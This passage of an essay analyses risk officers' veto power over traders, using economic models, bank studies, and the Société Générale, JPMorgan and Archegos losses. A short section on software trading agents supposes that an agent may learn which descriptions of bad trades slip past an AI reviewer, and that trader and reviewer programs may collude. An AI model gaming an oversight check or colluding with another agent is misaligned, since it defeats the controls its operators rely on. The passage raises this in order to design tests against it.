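These results look less favourable than Berg's, but the two studies measured different things, and small-business lending depends more on the loan officer's judgement than mortgage lending does. A veto probably works better when the risk officer can check the facts. He can calculate a position's VaR from the firm's own data, but a trader's forecast of a carmaker's sales is much harder to verify. If he relaxes limits for persuasive forecasts, he gives the trader a reason to exaggerate them.

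### Two imperfect reviewers

Even if nobody exaggerates, traders and officers make mistakes. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) studies how an organisation's structure affects the errors in its final decisions. Suppose a trader and an officer each approve 80% of good trades and 30% of bad ones, and their errors are independent. If both must approve, the firm makes 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the good trades and 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the bad ones. If either could approve alone, it would make 96% of the good trades and 51% of the bad ones.

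Whether the second review is worthwhile depends on the mix of trades. Compared with a single reviewer, it blocks 16 more of every 100 good trades and 21 more of every 100 bad ones. If good and bad trades are equally common, the firm gains as long as a bad trade loses more than about three-quarters of what a good one earns. If 80% of trades are good, a bad trade must lose more than about three times what a good one earns for the firm to gain.

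This calculation assumes that the trader is just as careful when she knows someone will check her work. Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Norman Sørensen (2014), in *Accept or Reject?*, drop that assumption. In their model, two people each have some private information about a single project, and one of them is biased towards accepting it. Take a case where half of all trades are good. The firm gains 1 from a good trade and loses 1 on a bad one, while the trader gains 2 and loses 1. If both people's information is equally reliable and follows the paper's simplest pattern, the results are:

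| Who decides | Bad trades the trader supports | Bad trades the firm makes | Good trades the firm makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trader alone | 44% | 44% | 89% |
| Both must approve | 69% | 24% | 80% |
| The trader recommends, the officer decides | 61% | 23% | 82% |

The veto nearly halves the firm's bad trades, but it also makes the trader less careful. Her support matters only when the officer likes the trade too, so she can back weaker ideas and rely on him to catch the worst. When she only makes a recommendation, he will go ahead without her support if his own information is strong enough. Her advice then matters mainly in doubtful cases, and she gives it more carefully. Garfagnini and colleagues prove that, in their model, the firm always does better when the trader makes a recommendation than when both must approve. A reduce-only officer can't use that arrangement, because he would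 have to open trades that the trader had not proposed.

Landier and colleagues predict that a veto will make the trader more careful, because she loses the chance to make a good trade if she proposes a bad one. In this model, a veto makes her less careful, because she has only one project and loses nothing by proposing it. A firm that wants its veto to improve proposals should therefore ensure that traders lose something when a proposal fails, for example by limiting how many each trader may submit in a week.

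### Should the firm keep a veto at all?

A firm could also let the trader decide for herself, or have someone else decide. Economists compare these options in a model where the choice is a size instead of a yes or no. Let *ω* be the right size for a position, anywhere from 0 to 1 with equal probability. Only the trader knows it, and she wants *ω* + *b*, where *b* is her bias. The firm's loss is the square of the difference between the actual size and *ω*. With *b* = 0.2, the average losses are:

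| Arrangement | Average loss |
|---|---|
| The officer chooses 0.5 without asking the trader | 0.083 |
| The trader advises and the officer decides | 0.061 |
| The trader decides | 0.040 |
| The trader decides, but no position may exceed 0.8 | 0.029 |

Advice works poorly because the trader has a reason to exaggerate. She can credibly tell the officer only whether the right size is above or below 0.1. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, shows that letting a better-informed person decide works better than asking for their advice, unless the conflict of interest is large relative to the uncertainty. He also finds that keeping a veto typically makes the firm worse off unless the conflict is extreme.

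The reason is again exaggeration. Suppose a refusal leaves no position, and the trader wants 0.2 more than the right size. If the right size is 0.1, she wants 0.3, but an officer who knew this would refuse, because zero is closer to 0.1. The trader might therefore ask for 0.45, which the officer would approve if he believed the right size was 0.25. That is worse for the firm than the 0.3 she would have chosen without a veto. By Dessein's result, when a refusal means zero, letting the trader decide is better for the firm whenever her bias is at most a third.

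Whether a veto works better than delegation depends on the kinds of trade the trader might propose. Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, finds that a veto is better at any feasible level of conflict if it makes the proposer abandon poor projects and such projects are common enough. Hu and Lei, in *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation*, consider a proposer whose preferences don't depend on the circumstances, such as a trader who always wants the largest position. They find that a veto is the best arrangement if the firm is more risk-averse than the proposer about departures from the status quo.

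A veto's effect also depends on the default, which is the position the trader gets if the officer refuses. Mylovanov (2004) proves in *Veto-Based Delegation* that if the firm chooses the default well, a veto can do as well as any other arrangement that uses no payments or random decisions, as long as the trader's bias always runs in the same direction. With a bias of 0.2, the best default is a position of 0.8. If the trader asks for 0.5, the officer can work out that she needs only 0.3, but he approves because refusing would give her 0.8. If she asks for 0.9, he refuses and she gets 0.8.

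Telling a risk officer that refusing a small position creates a large one would be odd. Capping positions at 0.8 has the same result and is easier to explain. The best cap is 1 − *b*, where *b* is the gap between the trader's interests and the firm's, so the cap should be higher when that gap is smaller.

Mylovanov also finds that the officer should have almost no freedom to choose a different size after refusing. If he could cut the trader's request from 0.5 to 0.3, he would, and she would inflate her requests to compensate. This favours a fixed limit over an officer who adjusts each order. But the officer in this model has no information of his own, whereas a real one may know that another book already holds the same position. The theorem also shows only that the good outcome is possible. The same rules can lead to other outcomes if the trader and officer expect different behaviour from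 each other.

A trader may also be unsure what the officer will accept. In *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2021), the proposer typically deals with this by offering the person with the veto a menu of options, which lowers the risk of refusal but requires some compromise. A trader could similarly submit three sizes of the same trade and let the officer choose one, and the officer would still not be opening a position of his own.

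### Which assumptions fit a software agent?

When the trader is a program, the firm can set several of the conditions these models assume. For instance, it can limit the agent to one submission per opportunity. If it also deducted losses in full from the agent's reward, an agent that maximised its expected reward would choose trade 2 in the example even without a risk officer.

Whether an autonomous agent would anticipate a veto is less certain. The human trader in the model knows how likely a refusal is and plans around it. If a firm adds a veto after an agent has been trained, the agent's proposals may not change, because it never encountered a refusal in training. The veto would then only block trades, which in the example means an average loss of $344,000 instead of a profit of $256,000. If the agent trains with the veto, it may learn to propose better trades, or it may learn which descriptions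 of bad trades get through, as the experienced Swiss loan officers seem to have done. Only experiments can show which is more likely.

The reviewing program needs testing as well. If its developers reward it for the book's profit, it has the same incentive to approve large gambles as an officer whose bonus depends on that profit. Penalising it for blocking trades during training discourages vetoes, much as the prospect of an argument with the head trader discourages a human officer. The two programs might also collude without any payment if both learn to maximise a shared reward.

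The assumption that the two programs make independent errors is most likely to fail when a firm builds both from the same model. If the reviewer repeats every mistake the trader makes, two reviews pass 80% of good trades and 30% of bad ones, the same as one review. A firm can check for this before relying on the veto by giving both programs past trades whose results they haven't seen and counting how many of the bad ones pass both.

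## Do firms with stronger risk functions lose less?

If vetoes stop bad trades and deter traders from proposing them, firms with stronger risk functions should lose less. Economists have tested this mainly on banks, which publish much more about their executives and losses than hedge funds do. Banks with stronger risk functions fared better in the 2008 crisis, but it is hard to tell how much of the difference the risk functions caused. The clearest causal evidence comes from mortgage lending at a single bank.

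### An index of the risk officer's standing

Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed American bank holding companies, which together held 78% of US banking assets at the end of 2007. They went through each company's annual reports and filings for 1994 to 2009 and recorded six things:

- whether it had a CRO, or an equivalent such as a chief credit officer, with responsibility for risk across the whole company
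- whether the CRO was an executive officer
- whether the CRO was among the five best-paid executives
- the CRO's pay, excluding shares and options, as a fraction of the chief executive's total pay
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in banking or finance
- whether that committee met more often than the average for all the banks

Companies have to disclose pay only for their five best-paid executives. If the CRO was not one of them, Ellul and Yerramilli assumed that he earned slightly less than the fifth.

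The Risk Management Index combines the six items, weighted to capture as much of their variation as possible. The average score for 2005 and 2006 was 0.68. Wells Fargo had the highest, 1.27, while Citigroup, which later needed a government rescue, had 0.48. But Wachovia scored an above-average 0.83 and still nearly failed in 2008, when Wells Fargo bought it.

The index measures the CRO's standing and the board's attention to risk, but not the CRO's powers. A bank could therefore score highly even if its CRO had no right to refuse a trade.

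### Losses in the crisis and over 16 years

Ellul and Yerramilli define a bank's tail risk as the average loss on its shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year, which is an expected shortfall. Over the whole period it averaged 4.7%. To study the crisis, they ran regressions that compare banks with different index scores after adjusting for size, profitability, capital, deposits and loans in 2006. The table shows the estimated difference for a bank whose score was one standard deviation (about 0.27) higher before the crisis:

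| Outcome in 2007 and 2008 | Bank with the higher score |
|---|---|
| Tail risk | 0.8 percentage points lower |
| Bad loans, as a share of assets | 0.5 points lower |
| Return on assets | 0.5 points higher |
| Annual return on its shares | 9 points higher |
| Holdings of mortgage securities without government backing | No clear difference |
| Derivatives held for trading | No clear difference |

These are large effects. The difference in return on assets is almost as big as the average return in those two years. Ellul and Yerramilli warn against applying the figures to normal times.

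The last two rows cover the outcomes closest to trading, and their results are the weakest. Banks with high scores seemed at first to hold fewer of the mortgage securities, but the difference faded once the regression accounted for the very largest banks holding disproportionately many. The study is therefore better evidence about lending and overall results than about trading books. The results for tail risk and share returns held when Ellul and Yerramilli added ten large investment firms, including Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns, to the sample.

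For 1995 to 2010, they estimated

tail risk this year = *α* + *β* × index last year + *γ* × other features last year + year effect

The other features again include size, profitability and bad loans, and the year effect accounts for anything that hit all banks at once. The estimate of *β* is −0.009, so a score one standard deviation higher is associated with tail risk 5.4% below average. An investor with $1 million in such a bank's shares would lose about $44,500 on a typical bad day, compared with $47,000 at a bank with average tail risk.

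Stronger risk functions did not seem to reduce banks' profits. A risk-function score one standard deviation higher was associated with a return on assets about 16% above average. Shareholders of banks with stronger risk functions earned more during the crisis, but there was no clear difference in other years.

The simple correlation between the index and tail risk is close to zero. Big banks tended to have both high scores and high tail risk, so the result for tail risk depends on adjusting properly for size.

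### Did the risk functions cause the difference?

A cautious board might promote its risk officer and also avoid risky loans. The index would then predict lower losses even if the officer did nothing. The comparison could also understate the officer's effect, because a bank that plans to take large risks has more reason to hire a powerful risk officer.

To see which was more likely, Ellul and Yerramilli looked at what banks did after the 1998 Russian financial crisis. If banks used risk functions as a remedy, those with the highest tail risk that year should have strengthened theirs the most. They didn't, and their scores stayed below those of other banks from 1999 to 2009. This suggests that banks' attitudes to risk last a long time, so the index may partly measure caution.

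Ellul and Yerramilli controlled for lasting attitudes to risk by comparing each bank only with itself in other years. The estimated effect grew from 5.4% to 13.2% of average tail risk, so a bank's permanent culture can't explain the result. A change in attitude still could, because a new chief executive who wanted less risk might raise the CRO's pay and cut back risky lending at the same time.

They therefore looked for changes in the index that a bank's own attitude could not have caused. Many banks strengthened their risk functions between 1998 and 2000. For each bank, Ellul and Yerramilli used the average increase among other banks of similar size to predict the bank's own score in later years. Higher predicted scores went with lower tail risk, but the estimates were significant only at the 10% level. If risk functions had no effect, chance alone would produce an estimate at least that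 far from zero up to one time in ten.

This method also assumes that the increase among similar-sized banks had no other connection with a bank's later risk. That is doubtful, because banks of similar size tend to face the same competitors and rules. For example, a 1999 law lifted some restrictions on what banks could do, which probably mattered more to large banks than to small ones. The predicted increase is also nearly the same for every bank in a size group, so the test in effect compares about ten groups of banks.

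Another test allowed for the possibility that a bad year changes both a bank's risk and its risk function. Its estimate was much larger and is hard to believe, with a one-standard-deviation increase in the index cutting tail risk by more than half. The estimated effect also differs between versions of the study. Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), a working paper with the same title, reported that a one-standard-deviation increase in the index lowered tail risk by 0.62 standard deviations. The corresponding published figure is about 0.19, though the later version covers more years and measures tail risk differently.

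Ellul and Yerramilli think that risk functions restrain risk-taking and that changes in banks' attitudes also matter, but they concede that the two effects are very hard to separate. That seems right. A strong risk function probably reduces losses, but these data can't show by how much.

### The risk officer or the board?

The index combines the CRO's standing with the quality of the board's oversight, so Ellul and Yerramilli also tested a separate measure of each. During the crisis, a higher return on assets was associated mainly with a well-paid CRO, while fewer bad loans, lower tail risk and better share returns were associated mainly with an experienced, active risk committee. Over the longer period, only the CRO's pay predicted tail risk, and neither measure did when they compared each bank with itself over time.

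In *Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks*, Hau and Thum (2024) cite their earlier finding that German banks with more competent supervisory boards lost less in the crisis. But an expert board may use its knowledge to take more risk. Minton and colleagues found that American banks with more financial experts on their boards took more risk and did better before the crisis, then did worse during it.

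Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) cite that American result in their review of earlier work in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*. To study whether it matters whom the CRO reports to, they collected data on 372 American banks in 2006 and followed their share returns and return on equity from July 2007 to December 2008. Banks whose CRO reported directly to the board did significantly better than the others, and banks whose CRO reported to the chief executive did significantly worse. Most of the other measures of risk governance, which included whether the CRO sat on the executive board and whether the bank had a separate risk committee, showed no clear relationship with performance.

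This qualifies the index, which gives a bank credit for a senior, well-paid CRO regardless of whom the CRO reports to. A chief executive who wants growth can overrule a CRO who reports to him, and the board may never hear of the disagreement. The finding fits the Basel Committee's current advice that CROs report to the board, but it has the same problem of cause and effect, because a cautious board is more likely to want to hear from its CRO directly.

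Aebi and colleagues also point out that a strong CRO may look like a poor choice in a boom, when he keeps the bank's returns below its rivals'. A study that covers only a crisis measures the benefit of his caution but not the lower returns in a boom. Ellul and Yerramilli partly address this problem by studying a longer period, and they find that banks with high scores earned somewhat more on their assets outside the crisis too.

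Risk functions can also weaken again. *Lending and risk controls for BHCs after the Dodd–Frank Act* (2023) finds that complex American banks affected by the 2010 law, which tightened financial regulation, increased their credit risk. The researchers suggest weaker, less independent risk functions and poorer monitoring of loans as possible reasons.

### A rule that brought in a veto

Berg's study of mortgages comes closer to a direct test of a veto, because the bank decided by a fixed rule which applications a risk manager had to approve. It gave each application a rating, from 1 for the safest to 8 for the riskiest it would consider. It also calculated the loan as a percentage of the home's value. Until April 2009, loan officers could approve any loan up to 100% of that value by themselves. From May 2009, they also needed a risk manager's approval for two groups:

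- ratings 6 to 8, if the loan was between 90% and 100% of the home's value
- rating 8, if the loan was between 72% and 90%

The risk manager had only a veto. He could accept or refuse a loan application, and his decision was final, but he never met the borrower or monitored the loan afterwards.

Berg had 76,372 applications from February 2008 to September 2011, which led to 31,603 loans. He counted a loan as a default if, within two years, the borrower fell 90 days behind or seemed unlikely to pay. For loans of between 90% and 100% of the home's value, the default rates were:

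| Rating | Before May 2009 | From May 2009 | Risk manager's approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.4% | 4.4% | Never needed |
| 6 | 14.2% | 2.5% | Needed from May 2009 |
| 7 | 17.4% | 3.5% | Needed from May 2009 |
| 8 | 16.0% | 4.8% | Needed from May 2009 |

Defaults fell everywhere, partly because the economy was recovering, but they fell more for rating 6 (82%) than for rating 5 (about half). After the change, borrowers the bank considered riskier defaulted less often than those it considered safer.

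Berg found that review reduced the odds of default by about 60% when he compared the change in the newly reviewed groups with the change in all other loans. He found a reduction of about two-thirds when he compared loans on either side of the cut-off between ratings 5 and 6 after May 2009.

Loan officers could have distorted the second comparison by altering an applicant's details to turn a rating of 6 into a 5. More bad loans would then have been among those not reviewed, making review look more effective than it was. *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* reports that low-performing loan officers manipulated ratings more towards the end of the year. Berg could see the details that loan officers had first entered, so he repeated the test using the original ratings. The estimated fall in the default rate shrank only from 3.3 to 2.9 percentage points, although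 it was now significant only at the 10% level.

The cut-off comparison is also fairly coarse, because it uses only two ratings on each side. The comparison over time doesn't have that weakness, but something else might have changed in May 2009. The two methods have different weaknesses and still agree, so the conclusion that review reduced defaults seems solid.

### What did the veto cost?

Applications that needed a risk manager's approval were also less likely to end in a loan (about 28%, compared with 43% of other applications). Risk managers turned down about one in five of these applications, which explains only part of the gap because it would lower 43% to about 34%. The rest must have other causes, such as riskier applicants or customers who accepted another bank's offer.

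Berg estimated whether review was worth it by treating the whole gap as loans that the risk managers had turned away, about a third of the total. Without review, about 5% of loans near the cut-off would have defaulted within two years. If review halved that to 2.5% among the loans made, about 10% of the loans turned away would have defaulted. The bank expected to recover about 69% of the money when a loan of this kind defaulted, so it would have lost about 3.1% of the amount lent. Its margin was about 1% a year, or 2% over two years, so turning these loans away saved a modest amount of money.

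This calculation assumes that refusals account for the entire reduction in losses. If loan officers also submitted better applications because they expected a review, the refused loans were not as bad as the calculation implies, and refusing some of them may have cost the bank money.

In *Session on "Risk Management"*, his comments on Berg's study, DeYoung (2014) asks why the bank had not introduced the rule during the earlier boom, and suggests that it might not be profitable in good times. He also notes that nobody knows how the rule affected the bank's earnings, growth or mix of loans. Lower defaults alone don't show that the rule helped the bank, because a bank can eliminate defaults by making no loans.

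Berg also considered whether review worked because risk managers knew more than loan officers. If so, it should have helped inexperienced loan officers most, but it helped experienced ones just as much. He attributes the effect to the difference in incentives. In one of his examples, an application counted the applicant's rental income from a flat twice. The risk manager noticed and refused the loan. A loan officer could have spotted the error just as easily, but his pay depended on how much he lent.

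Mortgages differ from trades, and a risk manager who has a day or two to read an application has much more time than one checking orders. In slides on the study, Berg remarks that the biggest losses of the crisis came in areas that required no second approval, naming automated lending and trading, but he does not test this.

### When a second approval changes the first opinion

At the six Swiss banks that Brown and colleagues studied, review led loan officers to inflate credit ratings by an average of 0.2 notches on an eight-notch scale. Loan officers had to give written reasons for adjusting the computer's rating, and credit officers reversed about one in six of these adjustments.

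However, loan officers didn't become lazier when someone else had to approve their ratings. Brown and colleagues found that they were no more likely to answer "average" to every question or to stop adjusting the computer's rating.

The comparison is largely between banks, since three of the six required approval for more than 90% of ratings and two for almost none. Only one bank had large numbers of ratings that required approval and large numbers that didn't. At that bank, the estimated inflation fell to about 0.09 notches after adjusting for loan officers' experience, too little to distinguish from chance. Some of the overall effect may therefore come from other differences between the banks.

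Qian, Strahan and Yang (2015), in *The Impact of Incentives and Communication Costs on Information Production and Use*, studied Chinese banks whose reforms in 2002 and 2003 gave individual loan officers more authority. Afterwards, the banks' internal ratings predicted loan outcomes better. Branch presidents still approved loans, so this isn't evidence against a second approval. Ratings were also more informative when the loan officer and the branch president had worked together for longer. The results suggest that a review works best when the person proposing a loan remains clearly responsible for it and the reviewer knows how far to trust him.

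A trading firm could keep a record of each trader's forecasts and compare them with what happened. An officer who can see that a trader's estimates are usually 20% too high can allow for that, even if he can't check the latest one.

### Officers who may hedge and officers who may not

None of these studies isolates the effect of denying risk officers the power to open positions. Ellul and Yerramilli compare officers of different standing, and Aebi and colleagues compare reporting lines, but neither study records whether the officers could place hedges. Berg compares a veto with no veto, and his result supports adding an independent reviewer. He doesn't compare reviewers who have only a veto with reviewers who can also make loans, so his result can't show whether the inability to lend helped, by keeping the reviewer impartial, or made no difference.

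A fund could use a rule like the one at Berg's bank to test whether letting risk officers hedge reduces losses. It could let them place index hedges for books with more than $50 million of capital, but only refuse, clamp and close positions in smaller books. Books just above and just below the line should otherwise be similar, so if those just above it had smaller drawdowns after the cost of hedging, the power to hedge would probably be the reason. The fund would have to fix each book's size in advance, or traders might shrink or enlarge their books to get the kind of officer they preferred.

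The experiment would be easier with software traders. A firm could run identical copies of a trading agent on the same market data, give one copy an officer who can only reduce positions and the other an officer who can also hedge, and compare the losses. The firm would still have to repeat the test in live markets, where the officers' trades would move prices.

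## Why have risk officers with the power to stop losses not used it?

Société Générale, JPMorgan and Credit Suisse each lost billions on positions that their own staff had the power to cut. Inquiries into the losses describe four reasons why staff did not use that power effectively. In some cases, the risk officers did not see the position. In others, they saw it and did nothing, or they objected and the business overruled them. Sometimes someone changed the measure or the limit, which made the position look acceptable.

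### Société Générale

Jérôme Kerviel, an equity derivatives trader at the French bank Société Générale, made unauthorised bets on European share indices. An official report published by Vie publique, a French government website, puts his positions at about €30 billion during 2007 and as much as €50 billion in early January 2008. The bank lost €4.9 billion on them.

Société Générale could have closed Kerviel's positions at any time, but its risk staff did not know they existed. *Mission Green* (2008), the summary of the bank's internal inquiry, lists seven occasions on which Kerviel used forged emails. He also hid his real earnings and reported much smaller ones, and a trader who seems to be making a modest profit doesn't trigger a limit on losses.

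Kerviel also recorded fictitious trades, which were harder to notice because of how the bank measured his positions. According to Risk.net's *Kerviel acted alone, SG report finds*, the bank monitored his net position but not the nominal size of his trades, and it did not monitor cancelled or changed trades. If a trader buys €30 billion of index futures and records a fictitious sale of the same amount, his net position is zero but his gross position is €60 billion. He can keep the net figure at zero by cancelling the sale before anyone tries to settle it and entering another. Gross limits restrict genuine hedges, but one would probably have exposed a trader like this.

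Kerviel's trades at Société Générale set off 93 alerts, but staff were too ready to accept his explanations. The derivatives exchange Eurex also asked the bank about his strategy in November 2007. The bank's inspectors found that control staff rarely broke procedures but didn't systematically check anything beyond what the procedures required. If the procedure was to ask the trader about an odd trade, a false answer could close the alert. *Reports highlight SG weaknesses* describes how the accounting firm PwC also found that the control teams had too few resources for the amount of trading.

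Reports conflict on whether anyone in the middle office, the staff who check and process trades, colluded with Kerviel in the way Landier and colleagues model. *Kerviel acted alone* reports that investigators found no accomplice. The middle office did uncover the suspicious trade that led managers to him on 18 January 2008. The bank then closed the positions very quickly, so it had enough power to act once it knew what he held.

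### JPMorgan and the London Whale

In 2012 JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested about $350 billion of the bank's spare deposits, lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives. The value of these contracts depends on how likely companies are to default. The press called the trader behind the losses the "London Whale" because the trades were so large. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) records more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits and advisories in the first four months of that year.

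The trouble began after the bank told the office in December 2011 to take less risk by reducing its risk-weighted assets, which help determine how much capital a bank must hold. The usual way to do this is to sell positions, but the traders bought new ones to offset the old, and in three months the portfolio's net size grew from $51 billion to $157 billion.

The bank's written policy required any unit over a limit to cut its exposure immediately, unless the people responsible for the limit approved an exception. The bank dealt with the first serious breach like this:

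1. On 16 January the office exceeded its own VaR limit of $95 million and pushed the whole bank over its limit of $125 million. The bank stayed over for four days.
2. On 20 January Irvin Goldman, the office's chief risk officer, told the bank's chief risk officer, John Hogan, that the most important remedy was a new VaR model. He expected it to cut the office's VaR by 44%.
3. On 23 January Hogan and the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, raised the bank's limit to $140 million until the end of the month. Each answered the emailed request with "I approve".
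4. On 30 January the bank's model reviewers approved the new model, although they had found problems that its developers never fixed. The office's VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million.

Nobody lowered the limit to match the new model's lower figures. On 6 April the office's VaR was $68 million under the new model, against a usual limit of $95 million. The old model would have put it at $192 million, about twice that limit. An officer with reduce-only authority and the old model could have refused every purchase that raised VaR from mid-January onwards, but under the new model he would have had no VaR breach to act on. In May the bank found errors in the new model and went back to the old one.

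The case for changing the model was reasonable. Losses should exceed a 95% VaR on about a dozen trading days a year, and Patrick Hagan, who designed the new model, pointed out that the bank had had no such days in the previous year. But Hagan worked with the traders and had never built a VaR model before, and the head of the trading operation had asked him for this one. The bank would normally have run both models side by side for several months, but it switched during a breach, at the urging of the people who had caused the breach.

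Another limit capped the office's loss if every credit spread (the extra interest that riskier borrowers pay) widened by 0.01 percentage points. The office was at twice this limit in January and more than eleven times by mid-April, when the breach had lasted 71 days. Peter Weiland, the office's senior market risk officer, thought the measure was crude because spreads on risky companies usually move more than spreads on safe ones. He had a point, but JPMorgan's Investment Bank already used a version that accounted for this difference. The office would also have breached the more detailed limits it finally introduced in May.

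The office also had one-day, five-day and 20-day advisories on actual losses, each set at $70 million. When staff added up losses for the longer periods, they left out any day whose loss had exceeded the one-day advisory. A loss of $80 million on Monday and $15 million on each of the next four days would therefore have counted as a five-day loss of $60 million, although the actual total was $140 million.

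Weiland told the subcommittee that enforcing the limits was not his job. Ina Drew, who ran the office, had hired him, and at first he reported to her, as the top traders did. In 2009 the bank had him report to the bank's chief risk officer. When investigators asked whether this had made a practical difference, he answered, "Not really." A researcher who looked only at formal reporting lines would have classed him as independent. The office had no chief risk officer of its own until January 2012, when Goldman took the job. He had never worked in risk management at JPMorgan.

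Drew, who was responsible for the office's profits, eventually stopped the trading herself. On 23 March, the day after the portfolio broke a limit she considered especially important, she told the traders to put their phones down. But nobody ordered them to cut the existing positions to end the breach. By the end of March the portfolio had lost between $719 million and $1.2 billion, depending on which prices the bank used to value it. It lost about $5 billion more after that. By then the positions were so large that closing them would have been expensive, so it would have been much better to act in January.

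### Credit Suisse and Archegos

Archegos Capital Management invested the fortune of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager. Much of its trading with Credit Suisse used swaps, under which the bank paid Archegos when a share rose and Archegos paid the bank when it fell. The bank hedged the swaps, for example by buying the shares, so its main risk was that Archegos would stop paying while prices were falling. To cover that risk, the bank collected a deposit, called initial margin.

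The law firm Paul, Weiss investigated the loss for the bank's board and reported its findings in Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021). In 2019, at Archegos's request, the bank had cut the standard deposit on its swaps from an average of about 20% of the position to 7.5%. The deposit stayed fixed in dollars, so if $100 million of shares doubled in price, a deposit of $7.5 million would cover only 3.75% of the position. Archegos could withdraw its $100 million gain and use it to buy more.

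A credit risk team, independent of the business, set two limits for Archegos. One allowed $20 million of potential exposure, the most the bank could lose at 95% confidence if Archegos defaulted. The other allowed a loss of $250 million in a stress test. Prime Services, the business that dealt with Archegos, was responsible for staying within both. It didn't:

| Date | Archegos's position | What the bank decided |
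|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Potential exposure over 10 times its limit | The credit team asked whether the business was comfortable with the deposits, and the business said yes |
| August 2020 | Potential exposure over 25 times its limit, stress loss nearly 3.5 times | The credit team agreed to a milder stress test |
| September 2020 | Stress loss nearly twice its limit, even in the milder test | A new oversight committee discussed Archegos but set no deadline |
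| February 2021 | Still over both limits | The bank raised the limits to $50 million and $500 million, just after lowering Archegos's credit rating |
| 8 March 2021 | Swaps of $20 billion, against $5 billion for the next-largest client | The committee decided to ask for $250 million if talks stalled, but the bank never collected it |

The business asked Archegos to short share indices rather than post a larger deposit. Suppose a client holds $1 billion of shares in a few media companies and shorts $500 million of an index. If the whole market falls 20%, the client loses $100 million instead of $200 million. But if only the media shares fall 20%, it still loses $200 million. The bank's standard stress tests moved the whole market at once, so the shorts reduced the measured risk much more than the actual risk. They also gave the bank more business with Archegos. Stulz recommends testing credible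 crises even when they seem extremely unlikely, and the same reasoning would have justified testing a fall in only Archegos's largest holdings.

In February 2021 Credit Suisse's credit team suggested asking Archegos for another $1 billion in collateral. The business refused, because that was "pretty much asking them to move their business". The business instead asked for $750 million and accepted $500 million, most of which was spare collateral that Archegos already had at the bank. Credit Suisse had a contractual right to demand more at three days' notice, but the business considered this a "nuclear" option.

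The business also worked on a new agreement under which the deposit would rise with the risk. Under the rules that already covered Archegos's other account at the bank, Archegos would have had to add about $3 billion. The head of the business's own risk unit, a former sales manager who had covered Archegos, asked for a less strict version, which would have required about $1.3 billion. Archegos ignored the proposal.

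While the bank waited for an answer, Archegos withdrew its gains. The business and the credit team had agreed that both must approve any payment to Archegos, and between 11 and 19 March both approved payments totalling $2.4 billion. The bank owed Archegos this money, so simply refusing to pay might have broken the contract, but it could have demanded a larger deposit at the same time. The following week Archegos's largest holdings fell sharply and it could not meet a call for $2.7 billion. Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion on a client that had brought in $16 million of revenue in 2020.

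Credit Suisse's investigators concluded that the fault lay with staff, who had failed to act on a risk the systems had identified, rather than with the structure of the controls. The analyst who covered Archegos for the credit team had raised concerns, but more senior risk staff did not press the business hard enough. The risk division had also lost 37 of its 94 managing directors since 2019. The bank later removed nine executives and recovered about $70 million in pay, according to Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse Claws Back Pay as It Faults Staff for Archegos*.

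### Would more power have helped?

Giving the officers more authority would have dealt with only one of the four obstacles:

| Obstacle | Example | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Officers did not see the position | Kerviel's hidden futures | Confirming trades with the other party, and a limit on gross size |
| Officers saw it and did not act | JPMorgan's 71-day breach | A deadline for ending any breach |
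| The business overruled them | The $1 billion request to Archegos | Giving the officer the final decision |
| Someone changed the measure or limit | JPMorgan's new VaR model | Approval by people who gain nothing from a lower figure |

Some cases fit more than one category. The 93 alerts about Kerviel gave staff many chances to find what they could not see directly. At Credit Suisse, the credit team let the business overrule it on the deposit, but it also agreed to the milder stress test and argued for temporary increases in a limit.

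Automatic limits would help most with the second obstacle, because nobody would have to decide to enforce them. An automatic credit-spread limit would have stopped JPMorgan's traders from adding to that exposure from January onwards. But an automatic VaR limit would not have stopped them after 30 January, because the new model put the office well within it. A firm that automates its limits needs to be at least as careful about who can change the calculations as about the limits themselves.

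Officers at both JPMorgan and Credit Suisse had reason to doubt their risk measures. Credit Suisse changed how it calculated potential exposure in January 2020, and afterwards neither the credit team nor the business trusted the results. Such doubts justify looking for a better measure, but not ignoring the existing one in the meantime. Other measures at both banks also showed too much risk, so the breaches were probably not just calculation errors.

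Inaction had also worked before. From 2017 Archegos had several times broken an agreed cap on how far its portfolio could lean towards either long or short positions. The bank gave it up to five months to comply, and it generally did. JPMorgan's investment office broke its stress limits eight times in the first half of 2011, sometimes for weeks, and later that year made about $400 million on a risky bet. An officer who demanded immediate cuts would have started an argument and might have cost their bank a profit. *Risk Management the Revealing Hand* describes a wider tendency for organisations to do too little even about risks they have identified.

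### The breaches that nobody investigates

Official inquiries usually follow large losses, so they overstate how often officers fail to act. Suppose banks have 1,000 serious limit breaches, and officers act promptly on 900 and ignore 100. Ten of the ignored breaches lead to large losses, but only one of the other 900 does. Investigators would examine 11 large losses and find that officers had done nothing in ten of them. They might conclude that officers almost never act, even though officers acted on 90% of the breaches.

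A bank also can't learn what intervention costs from the disasters alone. In this example, 90 of the 100 ignored breaches ended without a disaster, and some may have made a lot of money. To decide how strictly to enforce a limit, the bank would need to know what happened after all 1,000 breaches. Berg's mortgage study is more useful because it includes loans that went well and loans that nobody had to review.

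Successful interventions occasionally become public. After the 2008 crisis, David Viniar, then chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, told the New York Times about a meeting in December 2006. The firm's mortgage business had lost money ten days in a row, though not much. Risk managers and senior traders reviewed the positions and decided together to cut the risk, and Goldman sold some mortgage securities and hedged others. This supports acting early, but not necessarily limiting risk officers to reducing positions, since some of the protection came from hedges, which were new positions.

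JPMorgan's Investment Bank had concentration limits for the kinds of credit derivatives that the investment office traded, but the investment office had no such limits. The bank's regulator told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that the Investment Bank also actively enforced its stop-loss limits. The two units had very different discipline under the same chief executive, so a bank's overall reputation for risk management may be a poor guide to how well it controls a particular trading book.

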